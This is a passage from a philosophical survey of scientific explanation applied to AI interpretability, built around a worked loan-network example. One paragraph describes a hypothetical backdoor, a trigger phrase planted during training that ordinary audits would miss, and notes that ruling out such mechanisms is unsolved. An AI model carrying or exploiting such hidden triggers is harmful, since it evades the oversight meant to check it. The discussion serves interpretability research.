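The proposal requires no definition of interpretability to rate a piece of work. "This explanation of the loan network is actionable" becomes "officers who received it made different decisions, and the results were better", which a trial can test. But Orgad and colleagues do rely on a definition to decide which work to rate, since they cover work that aims "to explain or analyze an AI model". The meaning of "explain" is itself disputed, and "analyze" is broad enough to include the audit with eight counts, which Krishnan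 would offer as an alternative to interpretability. Orgad and colleagues also list understandability among their criteria for explanations that people use in their work. They therefore presuppose at least a rough notion of interpretability, but its boundary hardly matters to them, because an audit that improves the bank's decisions is worth having whatever it is called.

A better objection is that false explanations can also improve decisions. Suppose someone wrongly tells the officers that the network penalises self-employed people. The officers recheck those applicants' files and happen to find many errors, so fewer people lose a loan by mistake. The explanation was concrete and the trial validated the action, but the explanation was false. Orgad and colleagues do require tests of faithfulness, in which changing the part of a model that an explanation identifies must produce the predicted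 effect. However, they list these tests under work that modifies a model's output, not under explanations given to its users.

### Aims that seem to need an explanation

Krishnan accepts that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", and several philosophers have argued for keeping them. Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other solutions compelling, but reply that it is no reason to give up defining interpretability, particularly while people confuse it with related terms. Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick", because interpretability may be valuable in itself or, like money, useful for many ends.

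The comparison with money holds for the engineer. People save money without knowing what they will need it for, and an engineer who can read the loan formula may likewise find a discriminatory rule, a mistyped weight or a badly chosen pass mark without looking for any of them. But money is worth the same to everyone who holds it, whereas an explanation that helps the engineer may be useless to the applicant.

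Contesting a decision is harder without an explanation. Suppose the refused applicant missed only one payment, but the bank's file says two. An audit that compares approval rates between groups will not reveal the error. The applicant has to learn that missed payments counted against them and what number the bank used. Zerilli (2022) likewise holds that understandable explanations are important when someone needs to know how a decision about them was reached in order to challenge or appeal it.

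The bank could give the applicant what they need by running the network twice, once with two missed payments and once with one. The network refuses the loan the first time and approves it the second, and nobody has to understand the weights. This explains the decision, but whether it also counts as interpretability depends on the definition. Lipton would call it post hoc interpretability, while Rudin would not accept that it makes the network interpretable. So even the claim that an aim can be reached without interpretability is unclear until someone defines the word, which makes the word difficult to retire.

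Even where people need an explanation, current methods may not provide a suitable one. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing approaches to explainable AI often cannot guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support judgements such as blame. They conclude that the law should not require explainability unless it can do such things.

Safety may require more than explanations of single decisions. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that it requires understanding how a trained system functions as a whole, and that studying the system piece by piece doesn't provide this. If the bank's network also read a written statement from each applicant, whoever trained it could plant a rule to approve anyone whose statement contained a certain phrase. An audit of 1,000 ordinary applicants would almost certainly miss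 the rule, and nobody could try every possible statement. Orgad and colleagues doubt that external testing alone can rule out such a backdoor, but they also report that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved even for models whose weights anyone can inspect.

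## Good explanations as correct accounts of laws and causes

In the example of the self-employed applicants, a false explanation of the loan network led officers to correct real mistakes, but many philosophers of science would still call it a bad explanation. On their view, a good explanation correctly identifies what the thing it explains depends on, regardless of who hears it or what they do with it. Since 1948, they have disagreed about what this dependence is, moving from one theory to another in response to counterexamples.

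### Deduction from laws

According to Hempel and Oppenheim, we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and particular facts. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gives the argument this form:

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)
therefore E (the explanandum)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the conditions for explaining an event by deducing it from laws. The premises must be true, a description of the event must follow logically from them, and at least one law must be necessary to the deduction. For example, Newton's laws and the present positions, masses and velocities of Mars and the sun entail where Mars will be next year. Hempel thought such an argument gives understanding because it shows that we should have expected the event.

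A true generalisation need not be a law. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps explain why a particular gas expanded, but "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" would not explain why one of them is bald, even if it were true. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to state the difference. He would not define laws in terms of causes, because he thought that "law", "cause" and "explanation" belong to one family of poorly understood concepts and that defining one by another would be circular. People who try to define "interpretable" without using "understandable" have much the same problem.

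The refused loan fits the model. The law is that the network approves exactly those applicants whose score, 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments, is at least 4, and the refusal follows from this law and the applicant's income and missed payments. The law covers only one network at one bank, but it can still count as a law because it also determines what the network would decide about people who never applied. In contrast, the fact that every member of a school board is bald implies nothing about people who never joined it.

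The best-known counterexample is about a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ

so a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45°. This deduction explains the shadow. But we can rearrange the equation to get h = s × tan θ and deduce the height of the pole from its shadow, and the shadow clearly doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The bank's law can be run backwards too. From the refusal and the two missed payments, it follows that the applicant earns less than 50,000, but the refusal does not explain the applicant's income.

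A deduction can also rely on irrelevant facts. Suppose a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with a wand. All salt hexed this way dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this sample dissolved, although the hex had nothing to do with it. Similarly, the bank could deduce the refusal from the true generalisation that its network refuses every brown-eyed applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments.

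The model may also be too strict. Michael Scriven pointed out that someone can explain an ink spill without citing any law, by saying that their knee hit the desk and tipped over the inkwell. Hempel answered that anyone who says the knee "caused" the spill tacitly claims that a law exists. That may be so, but few people who give such an explanation could state the law.

### Statistics and causal processes

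Hempel had a second model for events that laws make probable but not certain. Under this model, if most people with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin, the penicillin explains why Jones recovered. The model requires the probability to be high, so if only 20% of treated patients recovered quickly, it couldn't explain Jones's quick recovery, even if untreated patients almost never recovered quickly. Requiring a high probability also doesn't exclude irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

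Wesley Salmon therefore required a difference in probability instead of a high one. Within a group A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Birth control pills are relevant to whether a woman becomes pregnant but not to whether a man does, because his probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them. This account also allows unlikely recoveries to have explanations, but probabilities alone do not determine what causes what. If two events are correlated only through a third, the third may have caused both, or it may be the middle link in a causal chain from one to the other. The statistical pattern is the same in either case.

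Salmon next looked for a physical connection. In his theory, a causal process is one that can carry a mark. If you scuff a baseball, it keeps the scuff as it flies. If you distort a moving shadow at one point, the distortion disappears unless you keep renewing it, so the shadow is not a causal process. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and dent each other. For Salmon, explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led to it.

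This theory also has trouble with relevance. Christopher Hitchcock observed that a billiard cue gives the ball momentum and also leaves chalk on it. The ball carries both to the collision, but only the momentum explains where the balls go afterwards. The birth control pills are a problem here too, since a man who swallows them digests them through a continuous physical process that doesn't explain why he fails to become pregnant. Salmon conceded in 1997 that tracing processes was not enough, and suggested combining it with statistical relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this can work, because different causal structures can produce the same statistics, and the differences between them may not show up in Salmon's processes and interactions.

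### Mechanisms and interventions

The new mechanists are philosophers who explain a phenomenon by the entities and activities that produce it. They draw most of their examples from the life sciences, where there are few laws to deduce anything from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. The entities include the cell membrane, its channels and the ions on either side. Their activities include the channels opening and closing in a definite order, which produces the pulse.

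Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential, the electrical pulse in a neuron. The model fits the pulse very well but leaves out how the ion channels open. For that reason, the philosopher Carl Craver regards it as only a sketch of a mechanism. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not make it worse.

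Describing parts and activities also does not show which of them are relevant, just as tracing the billiard ball does not show whether the chalk is relevant. Some mechanists decline to give a general account of causes and discuss only particular activities, such as pushing and attracting. We can know a cause without knowing any mechanism, as when a randomised trial shows that a drug brings about recovery.

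James Woodward's 2003 account deals with both problems. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that does not affect Y by any other route. A good explanation shows how what is being explained would have differed if its causes had been different. Extending a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp does not make the pole taller. Salt still dissolves without the hex, and a ball takes the same path with the chalk wiped off.

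Chance events can now be explained too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* sketch a condition for this, based on Woodward's work, with the example of a cat that dies after someone introduces a radioactive source. The source explains the death if the cat would not have died without it and if the source gave the cat a nonzero chance of dying, however small.

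Hempel would have complained that this is circular, because to intervene on something is to cause it to change. But the circularity is fairly harmless, because we can tell that someone has extended a flagpole without already knowing whether flagpoles affect shadows. We can therefore still do the experiment the definition describes.

For the refused applicant, who scored 2, Woodward's account directs us to questions like these:

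| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One fewer missed payment | 5 | Approve |
| Income of 50,000 | 4 | Approve |
| Income of 45,000 | 3 | Refuse |
| Different eye colour | 2 | Refuse |

Hempel and Oppenheim's deduction uses the same formula, and anyone who has the formula can work out this table. But their model requires only that the refusal follow from the premises, so it allows a premise about eye colour. Woodward's account excludes eye colour because changing it would not change the decision. His account also locates the cause more exactly. For the applicant whose file overstated their missed payments by one, the cause is the number in the file, not the payments they actually missed.

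### Explanations as things in the world

So far, "explanation" has meant something that people state. Craver (2014) argues in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* that the word has another, more basic sense. We say that a teacher or a set of equations explains the action potential, but we also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions explains it. In this last sense, which Craver calls ontic, the explanation is the part of the world that produces the phenomenon, and it exists whether or not anybody has discovered it.

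On this view, some phenomena could have explanations too complex for anyone to understand. Ontic explanations also cannot be good or bad, or right or wrong. "They just are," Craver writes. Only our statements, texts and mental models can be good, to the extent that they describe the ontic explanation. Craver imagines a teacher who tells students that black holes inside the cell produce the action potential. Even if the lecture is clear and the students feel that they understand, it explains nothing about nerve cells.

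Truth is not sufficient either, and Craver lists several ways in which a true model can fail to explain:

- It may only describe the phenomenon. Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from air into water, but not why light bends at all.
- It may only predict. The national anthem is a reliable sign that a ball game is about to begin, but it isn't the reason the game begins.
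- It may have gaps, like a theory that memory consists of encoding, storage and retrieval but does not say how any of these happens.
- It may include something irrelevant, such as the yellow fingers of a smoker with lung cancer.

Erasmus and colleagues agree with Craver that whether something is an explanation does not depend on whether it produces understanding, but they resist the claim that explanations are things in the world. That claim would support their own thesis that neural networks are explainable, since any network that exists would automatically have an explanation. They think this would make the thesis too easy to establish, because people who call for explainable AI want a text, not an object that already exists. *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) makes a more hostile objection, stated in its title, and stresses that things in the world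 do not aim at being good.

Who is right makes little difference when judging the bank's letter to the applicant, because Craver, like Erasmus and colleagues, would compare it with what happened in the network. They do disagree about Woodward, whose account Erasmus and colleagues set aside because it requires explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", which they consider a matter of quality, not explainability. That is a reason to separate explainability from the quality of an explanation, but not to ignore interventions, because whether one fewer missed payment would have reversed the refusal depends no more on the audience than a deduction does.

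### What the view requires of neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by the internal parts and steps that cause it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by four conditions that its explanations must meet.

- They are model-level, meaning that they concern the network itself. A chatbot also includes software that picks each word from the network's probabilities and may let it use tools. An explanation that relies on the reasoning a chatbot writes out is about this larger system.
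- They are ontic, so they refer to things that are really in the network. If someone says that the loan network is "cautious", this may help people guess its decisions, but there may be no part or process in it that corresponds to caution.
- They are causal-mechanistic. They go step by step from input to output without gaps, and do not stop at a correlation, a purpose or a general law.
- They are falsifiable, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, gloss as yielding testable predictions.

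The causal-mechanistic condition would exclude Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of the refusal, because their law connects the applicant's figures to the decision without any of the steps between them. The condition fits the accounts of Salmon and the mechanists much better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi keep the definition narrow on purpose, and say they do not mean to belittle other kinds of interpretability. They also point out that their own kind may miss things, because people deal with whole AI systems, and interacting systems can behave in ways that nobody could foresee from one network, just as nobody could foresee how a flock moves from one bird.

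They measure how good such an explanation is by its explanatory faithfulness. Suppose that an explanation gives values sᵢ for the intermediate results at each layer i, and that the network's real values there are xᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i

Behavioural faithfulness only requires the final outputs to agree. The loan formula is perfectly faithful to the network's behaviour, but it gives no values for the fifty nodes in each of the network's two middle layers, so it is not explanatorily faithful as it stands.

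It is unclear how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the purpose. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. To apply the formula, somebody also has to specify first which pattern in the nodes corresponds to which quantity in the explanation, because an explanation in terms of missed payments contains no list of fifty numbers to compare with the nodes.

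### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks, supplies this link and tests it by intervention. It treats the explanation as a small causal model h, and asks whether the network m behaves like h even when someone interferes with its workings. Let τ translate the network's values into those of h. Then for every input x, and for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart j in the explanation,

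τ(mᵢ(x)) = hⱼ(τ(x))

This is Barbiero's inference equivariance condition with interventions added, and with a hypothesis about the network in place of the user's own reasoning. If the intervention does nothing, the two equations are the same.

One hypothesis is that the loan network calculates 2 points per 10,000 of income and a penalty of 3 points per missed payment, then subtracts the penalty from the income points. Because the penalty may be spread over the whole network, the hypothesis has to identify it with some pattern of activity across a layer. The refused applicant has 8 points for income and a penalty of 6, which gives a score of 2. Another applicant, who earns 10,000 and has missed no payments, also scores 2, so the network refuses them both.

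A researcher then runs the network on the first applicant, but replaces the penalty pattern with the one recorded from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the score becomes 8 − 0 = 8 and the network approves the loan. Neither applicant would have got the loan without the swap, so the result is hard to attribute to chance. If the network still refuses the loan, then the penalty is somewhere else or the network does not calculate in this way. There are 4,221 possible applicants, so a computer can easily try all 17,816,841 ordered pairs. For a large model, researchers have to test a sample of pairs, and they report the share of swaps that give the predicted result.

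The test is demanding only if the translation τ is simple. If τ is complicated enough, it could do much of the calculation itself, and the match would then reveal little about the network.

### Three criteria for circuits

Researchers often have no hypothesis about the whole network and begin by looking for the parts that matter to one behaviour. They call such a set of parts a circuit. Wang and colleagues (2023) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

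Let M be all the components of the network and C the circuit. F(S) measures how strongly the behaviour occurs when every component outside S is switched off, for example by holding its output at its average. A backslash means "without".

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone does about as well as the whole network, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two stay alike when they are damaged in the same way. For every set K of components in C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
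- Minimality: every component v in C contributes something. For each one there is a set K of other components in C such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A hypothetical network has three components, A, B and D, and F is the number of points the network deducts for a missed payment. A deducts 3 points. B is a backup that deducts 3 points only when A is off. D handles only income. F is therefore 3 for the whole network, for A alone and for B alone, and 0 for D alone.

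| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | No: 0 points instead of 3 | No | No |
| A | Yes | No: with A off, the circuit deducts 0 and the network 3 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: removing D never matters |

Someone who tested only faithfulness would stop at A and never find the backup, B. They might equally have stopped at B and reached a conflicting explanation. The definition of minimality includes the set K to account for the backup, because removing B from the circuit makes no difference while A is working but a difference of 3 points once A is off.

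The criteria come close to Woodward's account because each compares what happens under different interventions. But they concern which components matter, so a circuit can meet all three without anyone knowing what its components do.

### Information that is present, used and understood

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers too often draw stronger claims than their findings support. They use existing results from brain research and neural networks, rather than new experiments, to separate several steps in this reasoning.

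The weakest finding about a network is that some information is present in it. Researchers establish this with a probe, a small model trained to read a property from the network's internal activity. Suppose the bank adds the applicant's age as an input, but after training its contributions cancel out before the output, so it has no effect on any decision. A probe on the first layer may still recover age. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. They also cite research on human vision, in which an object's category can be read from many parts of the visual system, although only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

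To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Even then, they may not know what the part they changed does. Suppose switching off a component raises the refused applicant's score by 6 points. The component might deduct 3 points for each missed payment, or a flat 6 from anyone who has missed two or more. Researchers could distinguish these hypotheses by testing an applicant with four missed payments. Switching off the component should raise that person's score by 12 points on the first hypothesis and by 6 on the second. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component does and deriving a prediction that differs from those of rival accounts, as in this example.

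Interventions can also mislead, because the rest of the system reacts to them. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, they disrupt the bird's singing at once, because the change disturbs other circuits that depend on the region. When they destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. In language models, removing an attention head (a part that moves information between words) can have too small an effect, because later components can partly make up for the loss, more so for some inputs than for others. Switching off a component may therefore overstate or understate its normal contribution. In the three-component network, switching off A has no visible effect, although A normally accounts for the entire output.

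Once researchers know several roles, they still need to find out how those roles depend on one another. In one experiment with mice that were preparing a movement, researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area on one side, and its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Evidently, each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which studying one side alone would not have revealed.

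A correct causal account of a network therefore requires much more than a convincing picture of its insides. Hu and colleagues add that even the choice of how to divide the network into parts is a hypothesis. Training the same feature-finding method twice may produce different individual features, while the broader patterns they belong to stay the same.

### Complete accounts that nobody can use

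A complete and correct causal account may be useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a quantity of gas that expands into a larger container and settles at a new pressure. Salmon's theory seems to require us to trace about 6 × 10²³ molecules and all their collisions, which nobody can do. Even if somebody could, the account would leave out the important fact that countless other paths would have led to the same pressure. Similarly, a log of every multiplication in the loan network contains the whole cause of the refusal, but doesn't show that most of the numbers could have been different without changing the decision.

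Craver replies that a phenomenon may have an explanation that our brains cannot represent, and that how to simplify it for an audience is a separate matter. Simplified texts may contain false assumptions, such as that a nerve fibre is a perfect cylinder, if these help show something true about the mechanism. This preserves the idea that explanations exist independently of us, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of many true texts about the loan network is the good one.

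Michael Strevens has a better reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its survey of causal approaches. He starts with premises describing everything that causally influenced the event, then removes or weakens each one as long as the argument still entails that the event happened and follows the order of the causes. What remains is what made a difference. An explanation of why a window broke would leave out the details that determined the exact path of each crack, because they affected only how the window broke. This method shortens the explanation by removing irrelevant material, without regard to what a listener could follow.

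For the refused loan, we can replace the 2,650 weights with the formula, since any network with the same formula would have refused. We can also replace the applicant's two exact figures with ranges, because the network would have refused anyone with at least two missed payments and an income below 50,000. The resulting explanation fits in one line of a letter and is still a correct account of what the decision depended on.

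Strevens's procedure may still produce a long explanation, however. In a network that recognises cats, thousands of details might each make a difference, and an account that kept only those could still be too long for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that their whole programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to handle new cases. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

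Others hope to find regularities at a coarser level, as physicists did with gases. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want mathematical laws for summary quantities, such as how a network's performance depends on its size. They remark that a map showing the world in full detail would be as big as the world. Such laws would partly revive Hempel's approach. They might explain why networks of a certain kind perform as well as they do, but they would not explain why a particular network refused a particular applicant.

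The procedure also has to begin with a definite explanandum. An income "below 50,000" is precise enough if the applicant wants to know why they were refused, but the letter has to give the figure of 40,000 if they want to know why they scored exactly 2. Both accounts are correct for any listener, but the applicant's question determines which one belongs in the letter.

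## Good explanations as those with the right virtues

A log of every multiplication in the loan network is as correct as the loan formula, yet few people would call it a good explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a log of this kind as a test case and conclude that it is a valid explanation but not a good one. It meets their conditions for validity because it traces every causal step and anyone can check it. But it compresses nothing and treats each input separately, and most of the weights it lists could be slightly different without changing how well the network performs.

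This verdict comes from comparing explanations by what philosophers call explanatory virtues, which are general properties, such as simplicity, that count in an explanation's favour. The verdict does not depend on who receives the explanation.

### Kuhn's five criteria

Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, was answering critics who thought he had reduced the choice between scientific theories to "mob psychology". He named five characteristics of a good theory:

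- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
- Scope: its consequences extend far beyond what it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relationships between known ones.

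Kuhn thought that scientists can share all five and still disagree, because each is imprecise and they often conflict. Copernicus's system, in which the earth moves around the sun, was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's, which had the earth at the centre. It became more accurate only after Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with other accepted theories, because the explanations of why stones fall and how water pumps work required a stationary earth. Copernicus's system was simpler, but only in one sense. It needed one circle per planet, rather than Ptolemy's two, to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, including why they sometimes seem to go backwards. But predicting a planet's position on a particular night, which was an astronomer's job, took about as much work in either system.

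Even accuracy can favour both of two competing theories. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had hardly tried to do with the older phlogiston theory. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more, and Kuhn held that they could disagree about this without violating any of the criteria.

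*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* warns that calling the criteria for a good explanation "values" or "virtues" suggests that scientists choose them freely. Two people can legitimately hold opposing values, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to avoid this problem by defining explanatory values as whatever scientists prize in practice and explanatory virtues as properties that reliably indicate truth. Under this definition, simplicity is a virtue only if it reliably indicates truth, whether or not scientists like it.

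### Fewer patterns and more conclusions

Kuhn lists scope and simplicity separately, but the philosopher Philip Kitcher combines them. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), he developed the view that to explain is to unify, and he worked it out in detail in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. On this view, an explanation is good if it belongs to the set of arguments that best unifies everything we believe, so nobody can judge it on its own.

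Kitcher compares such sets by their argument patterns. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, along with instructions for filling the blanks and for what follows from what. The loan formula provides one:

The applicant has an income of i (in tens of thousands) and m missed payments. The network approves an applicant exactly when 2i − 3m is at least 4. Therefore, the network approves (or refuses) this applicant.

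A set of arguments unifies more if it yields more conclusions from fewer patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that not just any argument fits them. Otherwise, "P, therefore P" would be a single pattern that explains everything. The loan pattern yields all 4,221 possible decisions, whereas listing them requires a separate argument for each.

This gives Kitcher an answer to the problem of irrelevant facts in Hempel's account. Suppose the bank explains the refusal by its true generalisation about brown-eyed applicants. If that generalisation replaces the loan pattern, most decisions go unexplained, and if it is added to the loan pattern, the bank uses two patterns to reach the same conclusions as before. Kitcher deals with the hexed salt example in the same way.

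The flagpole case is harder. We usually explain an object's size by how it came into being and what has happened to it since, whether it is a flagpole, a mountain or an animal. Deriving the height from the shadow works only for objects that cast one. Kitcher considers an attempt to extend the shadow pattern to objects that would cast a shadow under other conditions. An unlit pole would cast one if it were lit, a thin sheet of glass if it were coated, and the lining of an embryo's gut if it were unrolled. Kitcher replies that these conditions, joined by "or", are not a single property, so the extended pattern is really several different patterns.

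That answer relies on the distinctions that our language already draws. Kitcher admits that scientists also change their language to explain more, and that the problem could then return. Barnes (1992) argues that the theory cannot account for the direction of explanation at all. One reason to think so is that Newton's laws apply just as widely when we calculate the planets' past positions as when we calculate their future ones, so counting patterns and conclusions gives no reason to prefer explaining later positions by earlier ones over the reverse.

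Kitcher also reverses the usual order of causes and explanations. He holds that we regard the shadow as dependent on the pole because our best system of explanations explains the shadow by the pole. This seems unnecessary for a neural network, since a researcher can change one part and watch another to find out which depends on which, without comparing systems of belief.

### The likeliest and the loveliest

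The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) asks how the virtues of an explanation bear on whether to believe it. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) discusses how people often infer a hypothesis because it would, if true, best explain the evidence. For example, a detective concludes that Moriarty is guilty because his guilt would explain the fingerprints and bloodstains better than anyone else's would.

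The "best" explanation could mean the most likely one or the loveliest one, which would provide the most understanding if it were true. These can differ. Opium very likely puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", but this explains almost nothing. Similarly, the bank could say that its network refused the applicant because the network tends to refuse people like them. The loan formula is a lovelier explanation because it shows what made the difference.

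If "best" meant likeliest, the advice would be nearly empty, since people want to know how to tell which explanation is likeliest. Peter Lipton therefore takes the claim to be that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. He lists scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity as plausible sources of loveliness. Defending the claim requires showing that scientists tend to judge explanations with these features likely, and that they do so because of the features.

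The last step, showing that loveliness guides judgments of likeliness, is the hardest. Scientists may value precise predictions only because a precise prediction that comes true is stronger evidence, which follows from probability theory without any appeal to explanation. Peter Lipton replies that if loveliness and judged likeliness match so well, the match needs explaining, and the best explanation is that loveliness guides the judgments. This reply is itself an inference to the best explanation, so it is unlikely to persuade a critic who doubts that form of reasoning.

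### Explanations that are hard to vary

In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, the physicist David Deutsch proposes a single virtue that he thinks accounts for scientific progress. He starts with a Greek myth about the seasons. Hades kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and lets her go on condition that she regularly returns to him. Whenever she returns, her mother Demeter is sad and makes the earth cold.

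The myth is testable. It implies that winter comes everywhere at once, so a visit to Australia would have refuted it. Deutsch objects that its details are interchangeable. Persephone could instead have escaped, returning each spring to cool Hades's domain in revenge, which would drive heat up to the surface and create summer. This story fits the same facts, though it is almost the opposite of the original. If the Greeks had learned about Australia, they could have added that Demeter banishes the heat to the other hemisphere.

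The modern explanation of the seasons is that the earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Every detail of the explanation has a function. We know independently that a surface tilted away from a heat source warms up less, and the tilt also explains why the sun is higher in the sky in summer. If the seasons had turned out the same in both hemispheres, the theory's defenders "would have had nowhere to go".

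By this standard, "the network refused the applicant because the network is cautious" is a bad explanation, since "pessimistic" or "strict" would do equally well. The formula can't be changed as freely, because reducing the penalty for a missed payment from 3 points to 1 would turn the refusal into an approval. But some changes to the formula make no difference. Scores go up in steps of 0.2 when incomes are in whole thousands, so a pass mark of 3.9 would give the same 4,221 decisions as a pass mark of 4.

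Being hard to vary therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and it depends on which changes we consider. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, points out that enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other. Elton also distinguishes internal variability, which is how much an explanation can change while its predictions stay the same (as with the two stories about Persephone), from external variability, which is how much it must change to fit new data.

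Elton finds Deutsch's criterion, that a good explanation is hard to vary, similar to simplicity. An explanation with fewer parts has fewer parts to vary. But Elton reports that Deutsch rejects equating the two, because "Demeter did it" is very simple and very easy to vary.

### The virtues as formulas

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that many of these virtues are parts of one calculation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation E after seeing data x depends on how probable E was beforehand and how probable E makes the data:

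log P(E | x) = log P(x | E) + log P(E) + a constant

The constant is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The first term on the right covers virtues that concern the data, such as accuracy, and the second covers virtues that someone can assess before seeing any data, such as simplicity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt these definitions and add formulas for virtues that they take from Kuhn and Deutsch. Accuracy is P(x | E) for the data that the explanation was made to fit, and fruitfulness is the same probability for data that were unavailable at the time. If k(E) is the complexity of the explanation, its score for being hard to vary is

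hv(E) = log accuracy(E) − k(E)

An explanation counts as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score, meaning no small edit would raise the score.

Suppose an auditor has seen eight of the network's decisions and has two explanations of them. The first is the rule that the network approves anyone with at most one missed payment. The rule fits all eight cases, but gives each decision a probability of only 0.9 to allow for error. It takes 20 bits to describe, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The second is a lookup table of the eight applicants and their decisions. It gives each decision a probability of 1, but takes 7 bits per entry.

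| | Rule | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the eight cases | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 | 1 |
| log₂ of accuracy | −1.2 | 0 |
| Complexity in bits | 20 | 56 |
| log₂ of accuracy minus complexity | −21.2 | −56 |
| Fruitfulness on four new cases | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 |

The table fits the old cases better and has the lower score. But it contains nothing about new applicants, so the auditor has to guess. The rule does much better if its next four predictions are also correct.

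The lookup table is also easy to vary by this definition. If the auditor deletes one entry and guesses that case instead, the explanation loses 1 bit of fit and saves 7 bits of length, so its score rises from −56 to −50. The rule lacks only 1.2 bits of fit, so any addition longer than that would lower its score.

But the same reasoning shows that eight cases are too few to justify the rule. If the auditor deletes every entry and guesses each decision with a probability of one half, the score is −8, which is better than the rule's −21.2. The rule scores better than guessing only after 24 correct predictions, when its score is −23.6 and guessing's is −24. This is a sensible warning against elaborate explanations of scanty data, but it also means that the explanation with the best score may explain nothing.

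### Two matching coins

For unification, Wojtowicz and DeDeo divide the fit to the data into two parts. Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation predicts each observation by itself, and co-explanation measures how much better it predicts them together:

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

Suppose we know that two coins always land the same way up, and both land heads. Each had a probability of 1/2, and so did the two heads together. The co-explanation is

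log₂ [ (1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2) ] = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

The explanation gets this bit because seeing one coin tells us about the other. If the coins are independent, the probability of two heads is 1/4, the fraction equals 1, and its logarithm is 0. The logarithm is also 0 for any other explanation that makes the observations independent.

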